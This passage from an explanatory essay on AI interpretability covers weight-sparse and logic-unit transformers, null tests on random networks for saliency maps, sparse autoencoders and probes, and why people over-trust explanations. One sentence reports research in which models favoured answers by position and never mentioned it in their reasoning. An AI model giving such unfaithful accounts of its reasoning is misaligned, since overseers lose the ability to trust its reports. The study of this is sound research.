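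2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the other neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token.
4. The sign of that value decides which closing mark the model writes.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. These were enough for the task on their own, and removing them badly damaged performance. An attention map alone would have shown step 2 but not step 3.

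A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a simple list with one in ten gives 0.1. But a nested list with two in a hundred tokens gives only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted an error on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence for it than a tidy diagram.

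The bracket circuit also stores the depth of the list in the strength of a signal, so someone who recorded only whether the signal was on would miss the depth.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so knowing their role in this task doesn't reveal everything they do. In harder tasks, many neurons still had several roles.

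*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of a weight-sparse transformer's nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, though one weight may take part in many circuits.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with learned translations between their internal states. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. If the method scales, developers wouldn't need to deploy the sparse model, but they would have to check the translation too.

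### Units built from logic

Oskin's legible transformer, whose middle layers the logit lens could not decode, changes the units instead of the number of connections. Each MLP unit combines two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x), \qquad h = \bigl[\,A \odot B,\;\; A \odot (1 - B)\,\bigr].$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The two outputs represent "A and B" and "A but not B". If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. The architecture guarantees this operation, but what $A$ and $B$ respond to depends on training.

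To make the units decisive, Oskin added a penalty on values near the middle, $v(1-v)$. This nearly ruined the model. The average penalty for a value with mean $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v).$$

A detector that is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 1 also has zero penalty and is easier to learn. Only 2% of the MLP values stayed both decisive and responsive to the text. Adding a penalty on values that never changed and letting the model learn how logical each unit should be raised the share to 78% for MLP values and 50% for the values that attention heads move.

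A value is "legible" here if it is decisive and varies with the text, but a reader may still be unable to say what it detects. Only 39% of the MLP units had outputs in a nameable category of words when viewed through the logit lens. Correcting for each layer's coordinates raised this to 65%.

The clearest benefit is in explaining single predictions. After "The cat is much bigger", the model predicts "than". In an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 1,200 components contributed to that word's score. In a version that Oskin also trained to keep its units from overlapping, about 15 did. The largest contributions came from a unit that responds to "longer" and "more", a head that attends to "bigger", and a unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker". These counts include only what each component adds directly to the score, not the earlier computation that led to it. Other predictions,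 such as "be" after "They will never", still depended on hundreds of components.

Unlike the sparse models, Oskin's models matched an ordinary transformer in quality. But they had only 125 million parameters, each version was trained only once, and training became unstable when purely logical units made up more than about half of an MLP layer.

Even with simple units, the model spread its work across many of them. Removing any single "A and B" unit made almost no difference, but removing all of them nearly doubled the model's perplexity. In a late layer, one unit could detect a line break perfectly. The clearest of the more abstract signals there, which marks the start of a new clause or sentence, was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it.

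## Would the same picture appear in a network that had learned nothing?

Most models in use have none of these readable designs, so researchers usually interpret parts that nobody designed to be readable. To check whether a meaningful-looking readout depends on anything the model has learned, they can use a null test. They apply the same method to a network that can't have learned the relevant reasoning, because its weights are random or its training labels were shuffled. If the readout looks just as meaningful there, its appearance is no evidence of learned reasoning.

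### The outline of a bird

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the test well known. A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a classifier's answer. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

In one version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to those labels.

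Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its map of a bird hardly changed even when every layer had random weights.

Another popular method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Its maps changed sign almost as soon as the top layers were random, but people could still make out the bird. A row of four pixels shows how this can happen:

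| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the trained network | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Map for the trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gradient in the random network | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Map for the random network | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 |

Black pixels get zero from any network. If the map shows only the size of each number, not its sign, it highlights the two bright pixels in both cases. The outline therefore comes from the image, not the network. The researchers got similar-looking pictures from an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without a model or training data.

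### Features in a random transformer

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's states from a large dictionary of features. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means no mistakes.

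The trained and random models got similar scores. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to about 0.5.

The control also suggests why random models do so well. In a random transformer, a given word still enters as the same vector every time. If that vector is a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

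$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is the same combination with different arrows. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a word although the network has done nothing useful with the word. Real layers aren't just matrices, but in small experiments random layers with a ReLU also produced states that were easy to describe with a few features.

One feature in layer 20 of a random model responded to the five letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature more abstractly, as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something".

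Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most features still responded to only one or a few. Only trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. The researchers therefore criticize the average score, but don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

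Some defenders of autoencoders had already made a similar point. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter quotes an earlier random-weights test from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). In that test, the researchers also found many features for single words, such as "span" and "file", but couldn't make much sense of the others. The commenter argues that single-word features raise the average because they are the easiest to describe. This is probably right, and it means a high average is poor evidence of learned concepts, as Heap's team concluded.

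Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made part of the autoencoder random instead.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the states explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
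| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the "partly random" autoencoders could still learn quite a lot. In one version, training could move each feature's direction away from its random start as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, the direction has a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and 0.6 along a perpendicular direction determined by training. Other versions froze one half of the autoencoder but trained the other.

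Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying. They built the data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check which features the autoencoders had found. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to follow the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 places and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each, about 500 will pass by chance.

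In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research makes similar mistakes, and that correcting for multiple tests fixes only the easy cases. In harder cases, a probe does far better than guessing but no better than it would on a random network. They propose running the same method on $B$ randomised copies of the model and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1},$$

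where $T$ is the score on the real model and $T_b$ is the score on copy $b$. If there are 20 copies and none does as well as the real model, $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This differs from the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, which randomise the labels a probe has to learn and leave the model alone.

The tests covered three tasks, each with 100 random copies of BERT. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but none clearly beat probes on the random copies. This is probably because a random network still gives the word "waste" a consistent vector. The average of the vectors in a sentence then reflects roughly which words it contains, and the probe can learn which of them are negative. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

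The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160M. In this task the random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the layers added, not whether the model had learned any geography. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was far too large to be chance.

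*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction "a low bar". It proposes more broadly that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation should answer, report their uncertainty, and list every explanation that fits equally well.

Testing more interventions can shorten the list of candidate explanations. Suppose A and B each copy a network's input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either one alone seems to explain the output, because removing the other changes nothing. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which an explanation based only on B can't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out an explanation based only on A in the same way. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

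### Reverse inference and the Donkey Kong transistor

The paper also compares interpretability to reverse inference in brain imaging, the subject of Russell Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* A researcher sees activity in a region that is often active during fear and concludes that the person is afraid. But the same region may be active in many other states. By Bayes' rule,

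$$\frac{P(\text{fear} \mid \text{activity})}{P(\text{no fear} \mid \text{activity})} = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{fear})}{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{no fear})} \times \frac{P(\text{fear})}{P(\text{no fear})}.$$

If the region is active in 80% of cases with fear and 60% of cases without it, seeing the activity raises a 50% chance of fear to only 57%.

The null test measures how often the readout appears when the supposed cause is absent, a rate people tend to forget. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern is only weak evidence that a neuron differs from a random direction.

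A second kind of check applies a method to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried popular methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502 chip as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for only one game. Engineers know that these transistors do general jobs, such as part of an addition, so a neuroscientist who concluded from this test that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong.

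This problem affects ablation as well as looking at pictures. The ablation did affect the game, and the only mistake was in the name. Comparison with a random network wouldn't have exposed that mistake, because a random network couldn't have run any of the games.

### Why people believe the pictures

Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two interpretability tools to look for common problems in machine learning, and surveyed 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed generalised additive models, which compute an answer by adding up separate curves for their inputs. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An additive model's curves are the model itself, so inaccurate charts can't explain all of the confusion. Kaur and colleagues (2024) noted that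 several studies had found similar problems among practitioners and ordinary users.

People misjudge how a model uses its written reasoning, even though the text is easier to read than a chart. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's reasoning affected a later step. The researchers had worked out the answers by testing how changes to the text affected the model. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

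Interpretability researchers can also favor results that look right. Potts (2026) argues in *Methodological disaster zone*, the annotated lyrics of a song about the field, that forcing an autoencoder to use fewer features at a time makes the features seem more interpretable but probably makes the autoencoder less trustworthy. Potts adds that researchers generally give less weight to measures of faithfulness than to how intuitive the features seem.

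Older research in psychology suggests a reason for this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their own choices and instead name a plausible one. Outside observers tend to name the same cause.

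If the same picture would appear in a network that had learned nothing, a person reading a heat map or a chain of thought already has an idea of what a good reason would be, and accepts what they see when it matches. For example, carrying digits is a good reason to answer 95, and a bird's outline is a good reason to answer "bird".

The stocking experiment also resembles one by Turpin and colleagues, in which models favoured answers in a particular position and never mentioned the position. People and models may still fail for different reasons, since models learn to explain themselves from human text. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem aloud, but that reports given afterwards are less reliable. A similar difference exists between a chain of thought that a model needs for its answer and an account it writes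 later.

### What passing the test is worth

Passing a null test is only weak evidence for a readout, although failing one is good evidence against it. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and shade the pixels with the output. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests for saliency maps while explaining nothing.

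Researchers sometimes conclude too much when a method passes this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its saliency maps changed a lot when the weights were random, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced a method that removes the leftover outline of the bird. This fixes a real fault, but the cleaner map could still highlight the wrong pixels.

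*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A saliency map made from those gradients would then change whether or not it had explained the trained network well.

A probe could pass this test, doing better on the trained model than on every random copy, and still be recovering information that the model encodes but doesn't use to produce its answer.

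A network with random weights is a very weak test of written reasoning. It would write gibberish, so any fluent chain of thought would pass, including the false story about carrying digits. A more useful comparison changes only the part in question, as Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues did in their maze experiment by swapping the traces between mazes.
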